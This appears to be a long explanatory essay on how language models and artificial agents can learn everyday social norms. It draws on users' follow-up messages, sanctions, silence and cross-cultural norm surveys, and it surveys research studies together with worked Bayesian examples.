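Users who never press a rating button may still give feedback by typing "make it more formal". Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 per cent of the messages opened a conversation, about 40 per cent made a new request, and about 5 per cent repeated a request without adding anything. Another 26.5 per cent refined the request or commented on the answer, about 21 times as many as the 1.25 per cent that expressed praise or satisfaction.

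If that 26.5 per cent applied to the norm about titles, ten million messages would yield about 265 relevant follow-ups, compared with one heart. But the estimate depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite a different analysis of WildChat conversations, which found feedback in only 3.9 per cent of them. If each of those conversations contained one feedback message, the yield would fall to about 15. That is still more than one, and each message carries more information than a heart.

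Jin and colleagues turned the follow-ups into training data in two ways. In the first, a model reads the user's feedback and rewrites its earlier response. The rewrite and the original form a pair, with the rewrite marked as better. A technique called direct preference optimisation uses these pairs to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model at that stage.

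The second method covers requests that drew no feedback. A language model summarises each user's past conversations as a short profile, such as "prefers answers with statistics". The system then generates 64 responses to a request, and a reward model given the profile picks the best and worst as a training pair.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and had another model compare its responses with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons. Training on the rewrites raised this to 52.0 per cent, and training on the profile-based pairs to 51.3 per cent. Ten people compared the trained models directly with the untrained one and preferred the trained models in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of cases.

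Much of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Training the model on responses it had rewritten without seeing the feedback still raised its win rate to 46.3 per cent, so the feedback itself added about six points.

Filtering had a larger effect. The team discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, as well as other low-quality examples. With this filter, the rewrite method gained 23.4 points in the tests based on real users' conversations, compared with 2.5 points without it. Many raw follow-ups were unclear, harmful or inconsistent with earlier requests. Some also conflicted with common expectations, which is a problem for norm learning because a filter that removes unusual feedback could also remove an accurate report of an unusual norm.

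Training on a few interactions from each of 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

The profiles suggest that what a chatbot learns depends heavily on whose reactions its developer collects. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5 per cent appeared to prefer serious, formal and professional responses, while 4.9 per cent appeared to prefer casual, friendly and humorous ones. Meta's heart reactions pushed its chatbot towards the casual style. The two services had different users, so the contrast doesn't show that either signal was wrong. But hearts came disproportionately from emotional conversations, and a chatbot that learned its style from those conversations could easily be too chatty in an email to a client.

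### Finding the words that caused the complaint

A thumbs-down applies to a whole response, though the problem may be a single word. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the user's next message to locate the problem. Its method, self-distillation, relies on the probability that a language model gives each possible token (a word or part of a word) as it generates text one token at a time.

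Suppose an assistant drafts an email to a client that refers to "Ruth", and the employee replies, "We say Dr Keller in front of clients". The method runs through the same draft twice. The first time, the model sees only the original conversation. The second time, it also sees the employee's reply, with an instruction to use it as guidance. The training signal for each token is the difference:

signal = log P(token, given the conversation and the user's next message) − log P(token, given the conversation alone)

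If the probability of "Ruth" falls from 60 to 3 per cent when the reply is added to the model's input, the signal for "Ruth" is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3. If the probability of "meeting" rises from 40 to 42 per cent, its signal is about +0.05. Training makes "Ruth" much less likely in similar situations and leaves "meeting" almost unchanged.

In one example from the study, a user asked for a more formal version of a work email, and the signal was strongly negative for words such as "Hey", "Just" and "Quick". In another, a user who had requested an email then asked for the product of 27 and 4, and the signal was close to zero throughout. The method therefore mostly filters out irrelevant follow-ups without anyone having to label them.

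The model acts as its own teacher, so it can learn only what it can infer from the user's message. It can learn a lot from "We say Dr Keller in front of clients" but perhaps nothing from "hmm", even if every colleague in the office would know what the user meant.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model compares responses, and from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent on AlpacaEval but became slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Qwen3-8B improved about half as much on AlpacaEval and instruction following when it was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead.

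A control experiment supports the view that users' replies were responsible. Many of the responses in the conversations had disappointed users, and training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate those responses reduced its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent.

The team also tested whether a model could adapt to one person, using a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. The trained model beat the original in over 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95 per cent after 200. In another test, the simulated user's preference switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted, which is encouraging for learning norms that change over time. However, language models played the users and judged the results, and they probably express their preferences more clearly and consistently than people do. None of the tests measured whether the models had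 learned a social norm.

### Combining messages with purchases

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, apply a similar method to an AI shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They first train a model to give the highest possible rank to the product the customer eventually bought, then use self-distillation on customers' follow-up messages.

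The largest group in their classification of these messages involves something close to tacit norms. In about 66 per cent of 8,249 examples, the customer stated a requirement that they had not previously thought necessary to mention and that the assistant could have inferred from the customer's profile, the context or common sense. Only 8 per cent explicitly criticised the assistant for breaking a requirement. Leaving the larger group out of the training data reduced the share of customers' concerns that the assistant resolved from 60.2 to 56.5 per cent, the largest drop for any type of feedback.

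The assistant learned different things from purchases and messages. Training on purchases alone raised the share of cases in which the purchased item ranked first from 27 to 41 per cent, but barely changed how well the assistant dealt with customers' concerns. Training on messages alone raised the share of concerns resolved from about 55 to 60 per cent, but hardly improved the ranking.

The researchers also had to interpret silence. If a customer left without replying, they used a note on whether a purchase followed in place of the reply. In one example, a customer asked for clothes that could arrive the same day, the assistant listed items that would arrive the next day, and the customer neither replied nor bought anything. The researchers treated this as a complete rejection. That is plausible here because the assistant had missed the requirement, but a customer who leaves after a good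 recommendation may just want to think about it.

### One robot, three definitions of success

A developer's choice of signal can change what a system learns even when the system and its surroundings stay the same. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted in more than 1,400 encounters. The robot had six speaking styles, each combining a slow, normal or fast pace with either concise or detailed speech.

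The robot counted its successes and failures with each style. Before every encounter, it used these counts to draw a plausible success rate for each style at random, then used the style with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, favours styles that have worked well but occasionally tries those the robot has little evidence about. The researchers ran it separately with three definitions of success.

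| Definition of success | Style used most | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor rated the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of encounters) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| The conversation ended with thanks or a farewell | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| Robot and visitor each spoke at least twice | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

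Fast, detailed speech showed the clearest contrast. It was among the best styles for keeping a conversation going, succeeding in 70 of 117 encounters, but it never led to a polite ending in the eight encounters where that was the goal. Other differences are too small to mean much. Four styles achieved polite endings in 33 to 39 per cent of encounters, and with 96 to 148 attempts each, their order could be due to chance.

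Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers prolong conversations and so prevent them from ending cleanly. This doesn't explain why 36 per cent of encounters with detailed speech at normal speed did end cleanly. The broader finding is more secure than the explanation. A robot rewarded for long conversations would learn different manners from the same public than one rewarded for polite endings.

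Even defining a good rating required a judgment about local behaviour. Visitors in earlier studies had tended to give high scores, so the researchers counted a 5 out of 7 as a failure. With a lower threshold, most encounters would have counted as successes and the robot would have had little to learn from.

### A separate signal for unacceptable behaviour

A single thumbs-down can mean that an answer was useless or that it was offensive. In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018) propose giving people separate ways to express these. Their framework, STAR, builds on TAMER, an earlier framework in which a person trains a system by rating how well its actions serve a goal. STAR adds a second button for actions that are unacceptable no matter how effective.

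The system learns two models from this feedback. One estimates how effective each action is, on a continuous scale. The other predicts whether people would consider the action acceptable, yes or no. The system checks actions in order from most to least effective and chooses the first one that the second model predicts people would accept.

A system that checks for norm breaches separately can choose differently from one that uses a single combined score. Suppose a warm email that calls the head of department "Ruth" scores 9 for usefulness and loses 2 for breaching an office norm, while a stiffer email that calls her "Dr Keller" scores 6. The first email has the higher combined score, 7 to 6, but the separate check would reject it, so the system would send the second.

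The researchers tested the idea in a version of Tetris in which two artificial players took turns placing coloured blocks. Both had the goal of clearing rows, but they had different preferences about which colours were next to each other. A move was unacceptable under one social code if it reduced the players' combined satisfaction, and under a stricter code if it harmed the other player at all.

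When the system received only feedback on effectiveness, the players cleared many rows but made many unacceptable moves. When both kinds of feedback were merged into one signal, the players still broke the social code about as often as if they had received no feedback on it. With separate signals, they learned both tasks, and in the last three of ten games they cleared almost as many rows as the code allowed.

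The experiment's conditions were favourable. A program imitating a human trainer gave the feedback, so it was regular and consistent. Every move was either acceptable or unacceptable, and at least one acceptable move was always available. Alkoby and colleagues also assume that all members of a team share the same norms. The experiment shows that merging the two signals can destroy information, but it doesn't show that real users would keep the signals separate.

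A similar check might have helped Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only if a response also scores well for helpfulness, which would allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in reply to every unclear message.

People seldom use the buttons they already have, and would probably use a second one even less than the first. Another option is to use follow-up messages. Language models already sort these into new requests, criticism and praise, and could perhaps also separate "this doesn't answer my question" from "you can't say that to a client". This would depend on how well the model recognised social objections, and would miss every user who objected but said nothing.

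## How much language models already know about everyday norms

A language model can recognise "you can't say that to a client" as a complaint about manners because its pretraining text included a great deal about clients, titles and embarrassment. Feedback training starts from this knowledge, so how much the model gains from people's reactions depends on what it would have got right without them.

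Earlier projects tried to teach models norms from collected judgments. The dataset Social Chemistry 101 pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb about, for example, whether an action is rude, and NormBank records norms for particular situations. Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments, learned from about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank. This collection is separate from NormBank and includes Social Chemistry 101 and several other datasets (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*). More recent studies test what general-purpose models know without this kind of training.

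### Predicting what Americans consider appropriate

In January 2023, 555 Americans rated how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview, cry on a bus or read in church. The survey combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. Each person rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

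In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to estimate the average human rating for each scenario. They measured each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the average human ratings. They calculated the same figure for each participant, using that person's own ratings.

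| Model | Error | Error with whole numbers | People beaten | People beaten with whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The participants could give only whole numbers, so the whole-number columns are the fairer comparison.

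The models tended to make similar mistakes. All four rated mumbling at the movies as much less appropriate than people did, with estimates between 1 and 2 against a human average of 4. Mumbling generally sounds bad, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three models also underrated reading in church, perhaps because people were thinking of hymns and prayers while the models' estimates reflected reading for pleasure.

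### Why predicting an average favours a model

Participants gave their own view of each scenario, while the models estimated everyone's average view. So someone who personally doesn't mind swearing in a bar would get a poor score even if they knew exactly what others think of it.

The survey's figures give a rough idea of the size of this handicap. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the standard error of its average was typically 0.32, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, one person's rating would typically miss the average by about 1.6 points, roughly twice the models' error.

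Averaging several people's ratings cancels out much of their individual variation. The expected error of the average of n people's ratings is about 1.6/√n, so by this estimate GPT-4.5, with an error of 0.68, did about as well as a group of five or six people. That is less surprising than beating each of the 555 participants individually.

A language model has learned from text by a vast number of people, so it already has something like the advantage of a crowd. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that models represent the average contributor to their training data and are more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in that data.

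A follow-up from the same research group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), asked 320 people to estimate the averages too, which made the comparison fairer. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if every behaviour were simply right or wrong. But their errors differed, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models made the same errors. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked best.

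### Differences between 90 societies

A model could predict American norms well and still give poor advice elsewhere. Researchers can check for this using the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). In the study, 25,422 participants in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of 10 situations, for a total of 150 scenarios, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

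In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average for every scenario. The models made societies look too similar, estimating differences that were 43 to 49 per cent of the measured size, or 47 to 54 per cent after correcting for chance variation in the survey.

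The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in the pattern of differences, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Averaged across scenarios, the four models' correlations ranged from .23 to .33.

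Within a single society, by contrast, the correlation across scenarios was between .83 and .87. A model can achieve this by learning norms that hold almost everywhere, such as that laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. It could score well within each of the 90 societies even if it gave identical answers for all of them.

The models' advantage over individuals also shrank. On average, they beat between 46 and 82 per cent of a society's respondents, and GPT-5.4 beat only 2 per cent in its worst society. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. A user who doesn't mention a country may therefore get advice based on the model's estimates of American norms.

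The models were also poor at identifying how norms had changed. The researchers compared the survey with an earlier one from 2000 to 2003 and asked the models to estimate norms at both times. Three of the four models got the direction of change right less than 56 per cent of the time, the score from guessing that every norm had loosened.

### Prompts in local languages

English prompts might not draw out what a model learned from text in other languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Average correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the local-language prompts removed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall in estimated differences.

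Larger differences were not always more accurate. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra variation matched the survey better in only two of the four models. Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia was cleaner because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences measured between them, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the models may lack knowledge of particular societies, or that they may have this knowledge but the prompts fail to draw it out or the models convert it poorly into numbers. The survey sample could also explain some of the errors, since about 70 per cent of respondents in an average society were students. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy, so the sample probably isn't the main explanation.

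The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in 48 nations, with models reflecting Western moral values more accurately and stereotyping those of other populations, especially in the Middle East.

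### Norms that people discuss and norms they only follow

Accuracy varied greatly by behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation with the survey was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar, even after the researchers controlled for how much societies differed.

One possible explanation is that people write more about norms when breaking them causes embarrassment or offence. Travel guides warn tourists about kissing in public, and newspapers report rows about it. Few people write down when it is acceptable to talk in a waiting room, although they may notice when someone gets it wrong. If this explanation is right, models learn least about the norms that people follow without discussing them.

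Eriksson and colleagues consider this explanation provisional. They tested only 15 behaviours and did not count how often each norm appears in training data. Vulgarity may also matter for another reason, such as a link with broader values that models represent well.

If this explanation is right, people's reactions would be useful for revealing norms that nobody has written about, as a pause after someone says "Ruth" can do. But a developer who collects reactions mainly to familiar requests may be paying for information the model already has.

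### What people do about a breach

Knowing that people disapprove of something is different from knowing what they will do about it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri (2026), studied second-order norms, which are shared expectations about who should react to a breach and how. They took 450 everyday breaches from Social Chemistry 101, such as wearing a friend's underwear.

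The researchers asked 871 people how the person responsible and various observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, informing an authority and staying away. The researchers then asked six models the same questions.

People expected reactions to depend on the relationship. "Do nothing" made up 22 per cent of their answers for family and close friends, 38 per cent for coworkers and acquaintances, and 60 per cent for strangers. Close friends have some standing to complain, but a stranger who intervenes may also be breaking a norm.

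The models expected more punishment and intervention than people did. They predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, although the three commercial models and one of the open models predicted inaction more often for strangers. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models tended to replace gossip with confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

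The study compares models with people's expectations, not with observed behaviour. People often overestimate how strongly others will enforce a norm, so the models may be even further from what would actually happen.

Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint. This resembles the explanation for vulgar behaviour, since people who notice a breach and let it pass usually leave no record. They also mention that training after pretraining may reward decisive judgments. They tested only models that had already undergone this training, so they could not tell which explanation is right.

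The bias matters for a system that learns from silence. If the system expects people to object to almost every breach, it will treat their silence as stronger evidence of approval than it is.

### Predicting a judgment, acting on it and learning a new norm

Most of these studies test whether a model can predict people's judgments. An assistant also has to act on those judgments when they conflict with something else, such as a user's request. For example, a model might correctly predict that clients dislike being addressed by their first names and still write "Dear Ruth" because the user asked for a warm tone.

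*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) comes closer to testing action. The study made models choose between a local norm and a conflicting personal preference, such as waiting for the host at a dinner in India or starting while the food is hot. Llama often allowed the preference, while Mistral almost always followed the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it.

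The options stated what the norm required, so the contrast mainly reflects how much weight each model gave it. Neither choice was necessarily wrong, since people disagreed about these situations too. The models only had to choose an option, which is easier than following a norm throughout a long conversation.

Learning an unfamiliar norm is a separate ability. Suppose an office uses first names with clients and titles in the kitchen. A model that relied on its general knowledge of manners would get this wrong. It would have to learn the custom from colleagues' reactions. High scores on tests of American norms don't show that a model has this ability, so some researchers test models on invented norms that appear in no training text.

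### What feedback adds to pretraining

Comparing a model before and after its later training gives some idea of what that training adds. Alizadeh and colleagues tested four models on a sample of everyday moral judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The chatbot versions did better than the versions with only pretraining, by about 8 percentage points for the two Llama models.

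The researchers then used a method that needs no human labels. It starts with a few randomly labelled statements and repeatedly adds or changes labels, searching for a set that has no contradictions and in which the pretrained model can easily predict each label from the others. For every model, the resulting labels agreed with people's judgments at least 81 per cent of the time, more often than the chatbot versions did. Much of the knowledge was therefore already present after pretraining, and later training may have partly made it easier to use.

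In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through each stage of Tulu 3, a published training process. At each stage, the model received short descriptions of people from 12 countries and predicted their answers to questions from the World Values Survey. Ziaei compared the spread of the model's answers with that of the real answers, on a scale where 1 means an equal spread.

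| Stage | Correct answers | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Imitating example responses | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Learning from preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The model changed most when it learned to imitate example responses. Its answers lost much of their variety, especially for the non-Western countries, while its accuracy rose by less than one point. Preference training, the stage most like learning from people's reactions, had little effect. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that other models' values also mostly took shape during imitation and rarely changed in later preference training.

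Neither study tested everyday norms, and training on preferences can change behaviour in other ways. Borah and colleagues found that later training made Llama more willing to allow personal preferences but made Mistral follow norms more strictly. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models before and after such training. The earlier versions were far better at predicting people's choices in repeated games, where players retaliate and return favours, while the later versions did better in one-shot textbook games. This fits the suspicion that later training favours tidy ideas of how people ought to behave, but it doesn't show that the training caused the harsh predictions about breaches.

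Evidence from inside models also points to pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that internal distinctions between kinds of moral content form during pretraining and that later training selectively alters them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for text matching its English answers to moral questions. Pretraining supplied 96.4 per cent of the matching documents and later training 2.8 per cent. But the pretraining data is much larger, and the model didn't necessarily learn its answers from the matching documents.

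None of these studies isolates what a model learns about everyday norms from the reactions of a large population. The chatbot versions had learned from example responses as well as preferences, and the studies that separate these two stages of training measured broad values. Jin and colleagues' test of rewritten answers, in which users' feedback added about six points, had a suitable control but measured the general quality of responses.

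A direct test could use three copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on conversations with users' real reactions, train another on the same conversations with the reactions shuffled at random, and leave the third unchanged. They would then test all three on well-known norms, local norms that people rarely write about, and behavior in conversation. Any advantage of the first copy over the second would come from the link between what the model did and how people reacted.

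## Inferring a norm from approval, disapproval and silence

A newcomer who doesn't know a norm has to infer it by finding the rule that best explains people's reactions. Suppose the new employee in Ruth Keller's office has three ideas about how to address her. Staff might use her title in front of clients, they might use it in every meeting, or there might be no rule.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, turns this into a calculation. The learner gives each candidate norm a starting probability. After each event, it multiplies that probability by how likely the event would be if the candidate were the real norm, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. For any two candidates, this means:

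new odds = old odds × P(event, if the first norm is real) / P(event, if the second norm is real)

Suppose colleagues react to 80 per cent of breaches and to 5 per cent of innocent remarks, perhaps because they misheard or are tired. A reaction to "Ruth" is then 16 times as likely if a norm forbids the name as if none does (0.80/0.05). Each time someone does what a candidate norm forbids and nobody reacts, the odds that the norm exists fall to about 21 per cent of their previous value (0.20/0.95). After three such acts, the odds are about 0.9 per cent of their original value.

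In the table below, the newcomer starts out thinking the three ideas are equally likely. A colleague then corrects the newcomer for saying "Ruth" to a client. Over the next few weeks, the newcomer says "Ruth" in three internal meetings and nobody reacts.

| Candidate norm | Start | After the correction | After three silences | Same events, if colleagues react to only 10% of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
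| Use her title in front of clients | 33.3% | 48.5% | 93.3% | 42.5% |
| Use her title in every meeting | 33.3% | 48.5% | 0.9% | 36.2% |
| No rule | 33.3% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 21.3% |

The correction doesn't distinguish the first two candidates, because both forbid saying "Ruth" to a client. Only one of them forbids saying it at an internal meeting, so the silences do distinguish them. A learner can't choose between candidates by watching events that both predict equally well, however many it sees.

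### What weak enforcement does to the evidence

If colleagues react to only 10 per cent of breaches, the same events provide very little evidence. A reaction only doubles the odds that a norm exists, and a silence lowers them by about 5 per cent (0.90/0.95). It therefore takes about 87 acts that draw no reaction to provide the certainty that three provided under strict enforcement.

Diffuse feedback usually resembles this second case, since most users who dislike an email say nothing about it. A company with a million users can easily collect 87 relevant occasions, but adding them up makes sense only if the same norm applies to all of them. Silence from offices where everyone uses first names is not evidence about the norm in Dr Keller's office.

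Stray reactions also do more harm to the inference when enforcement is weak. If colleagues reacted to 0.5 per cent of innocent remarks instead of 5 per cent, one reaction would multiply the odds by 20 instead of 2, and about 47 silences would provide as much evidence as 87 do at the higher rate. Filtering out stray reactions may therefore help more than recording more silences.

The learner also needs to know how often the community reacts to breaches. Suppose a norm exists and colleagues react to one breach in ten, but the learner assumes they react to eight in ten. After ten breaches, it has typically seen one reaction and nine silences, and has divided its odds that the norm exists by about 77,000. Language models could easily make this mistake, since Rai and colleagues found that the models expect more punishment than people do.

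The calculation assumes that events are independent and that every silence is a choice. But three silences from one easy-going colleague are weaker evidence than three from different people, and silence is no evidence if nobody heard the remark.

### A public record of sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation that treats silence as a choice. Artificial agents moved around a grid and could zap one another with a beam that froze the target for 25 steps. An agent had an opportunity to punish whenever another agent was within range. The simulation recorded a zap as disapproval and an unused opportunity as approval, and every agent could learn from the whole record. The researchers compare this to driving, where anyone within earshot could honk at a bad driver but usually doesn't.

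Each agent used the record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimated how likely the group was to punish the behaviour in view. Agents received a bonus for zapping when this estimate was at least 50 per cent, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it was lower.

In one game, agents planted red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster when it made up a larger share of the total. Everyone did best if the group settled on one colour, but half the agents preferred red, half preferred green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Groups with classifiers converged more strongly on a single colour and collected more reward, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. They zapped about as often as groups without classifiers, so the improvement must have come from their choice of whom to zap.

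Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to zap blue planters less early on, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the agents kept enforcing it.

The researchers varied the design in a second game, about cleaning up pollution. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but not as well as those with the public record. In another variation, the classifiers kept learning throughout instead of stopping at a fixed point, and the groups' rewards rose early and then fell. This is possibly because agents had stopped doing what the group punished, so the record no longer contained examples of it and the classifiers stopped labeling it as wrong. A chatbot that developers retrain on recent reactions might lose a norm in the same way, because it had followed the norm well.

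The 50 per cent threshold would be a poor choice for diffuse feedback. If a community punished one breach in ten, an accurate classifier would predict a 10 per cent chance of punishment for each breach, and the agent would treat breaches as approved. A Bayesian learner avoids this error because it treats the rule and how often people enforce it as separate unknowns.

### How pointless rules can help

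Some norms guard against harm that a learner would struggle to discover alone. Some Latin American groups cook maize with ash, which helps the body absorb niacin and prevents a disease called pellagra. They generally explain the practice only as a tradition.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues created a similar problem for artificial agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). The agents collected berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point for each further berry. By then, the agent had usually eaten many other berries and couldn't easily tell which one had poisoned it.

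In some runs, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the other agents. An agent that punished this offender gained 15 points and the offender lost 35, while an agent that punished an innocent agent lost 20. In other runs, agents also changed colour if they ate one particular harmless berry.

The taboo on the poisonous berry benefited the agents. Adding the pointless taboo helped them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and improved their results in the middle stages of learning. This was probably because it gave them more practice at spotting an offender, aiming and firing, which both taboos required. But the change of colour revealed who had broken a rule, so the agents never had to infer the rules from sanctions alone.

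In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, members used silly rules, which bring nobody a direct material benefit, to learn how reliably their group enforced its norms. Each interaction in a group of 100 involved a potential victim and a bystander, who signalled in advance whether they would punish a breach. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 point if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 point otherwise. Before other deductions, membership was therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gained nor lost points but still learned whether the bystander was a punisher.

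Members estimated the share of punishers with a simple form of Bayes' rule:

estimate = (α + punishers seen) / (α + β + everyone seen)

Here α and β represent the member's initial belief, as if they had already met α punishers and β non-punishers. Suppose a false rumour leaves a member with α = 2 and β = 8, an estimate of 20 per cent, when the true share is 80 per cent. Ten important interactions would typically raise the estimate to 10/20, or 50 per cent, which is borderline. If three silly interactions accompanied each important one, the member would see 40 bystanders in the same time, and the estimate would typically reach 34/50, or 68 per cent.

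In the simulations, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members after a false alarm. They also broke up faster when the share of punishers really had fallen too low, which protected members from staying in a failing group. Both benefits depended on punishers losing very few points to the rules. When punishers lost 0.02 points per interaction, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

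A learner could use trivial rules it already knows to estimate how often people object when a norm is broken. For example, reactions to breaches of an office dress code give some idea of whether colleagues object to eight breaches in ten or only one. The learner needs that estimate to interpret silence about anything else. People may enforce some norms more strictly than others, so the estimate is only a starting point.

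### Learning from compliance alone

When a community follows its norms, there are few sanctions to learn from. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, removed sanctions and had an agent infer norms from how others behaved. Their learner assumes that everyone shares a set of norms and otherwise pursues their own interests. If an agent walks past apples in a neighbour's territory, a norm against taking them explains this better than self-interest does. Compliance is therefore most informative when it conflicts with self-interest.

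The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and updated the probabilities of 68 candidate norms, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent polluted. For each candidate, it calculated how likely the agents' moves would be if those agents took that norm into account when planning. The researchers counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 95 per cent.

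When the experienced agents followed five norms, the learner found 83 per cent of them on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it inferred were real. It inferred roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Some false norms came from coincidences. Regular cleaning kept river pollution below 55 per cent, so agents never moved about when it was higher, and the learner inferred that a norm forbade it.

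Other false norms arose because the learner, to save time, assessed each candidate as if it were the only norm in force. A real norm and several close variants could therefore all receive credit for the same behaviour. The office example avoids this by weighing the three candidates against each other.

The learner could also miss a norm that people found hard to follow. Farmers had a duty to pay cleaners in apples, but had to chase them around the grid to do so. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this duty was 40 per cent, because it often mistook failed attempts to comply for the absence of a norm. Sanctions could correct this error, since people who object to a missed payment show that they expect one.

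### NormGym: 50 invented norms

These simulated agents could consider only the possibilities their designers had built in. Language models have no such limit, and *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests them on invented norms. In the test, a language model controls a newcomer in a grid world with five to nine other agents.

The 50 norms include leaving by the left door, standing still on every third turn, queuing in a zigzag, and sitting in the area that matches the colour of one's shirt. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X visible to everyone appears on it for one step. The X appears after every breach and at no other time, so a perfect reasoner could reject a candidate norm after seeing a single act that the candidate forbids go unmarked.

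The newcomer spends 200 steps in a café while pursuing goals such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At each step, the model chooses a move and updates a written hypothesis about the norm. The researchers then hold the final hypothesis fixed and run six test episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm. An episode is a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

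| Model | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
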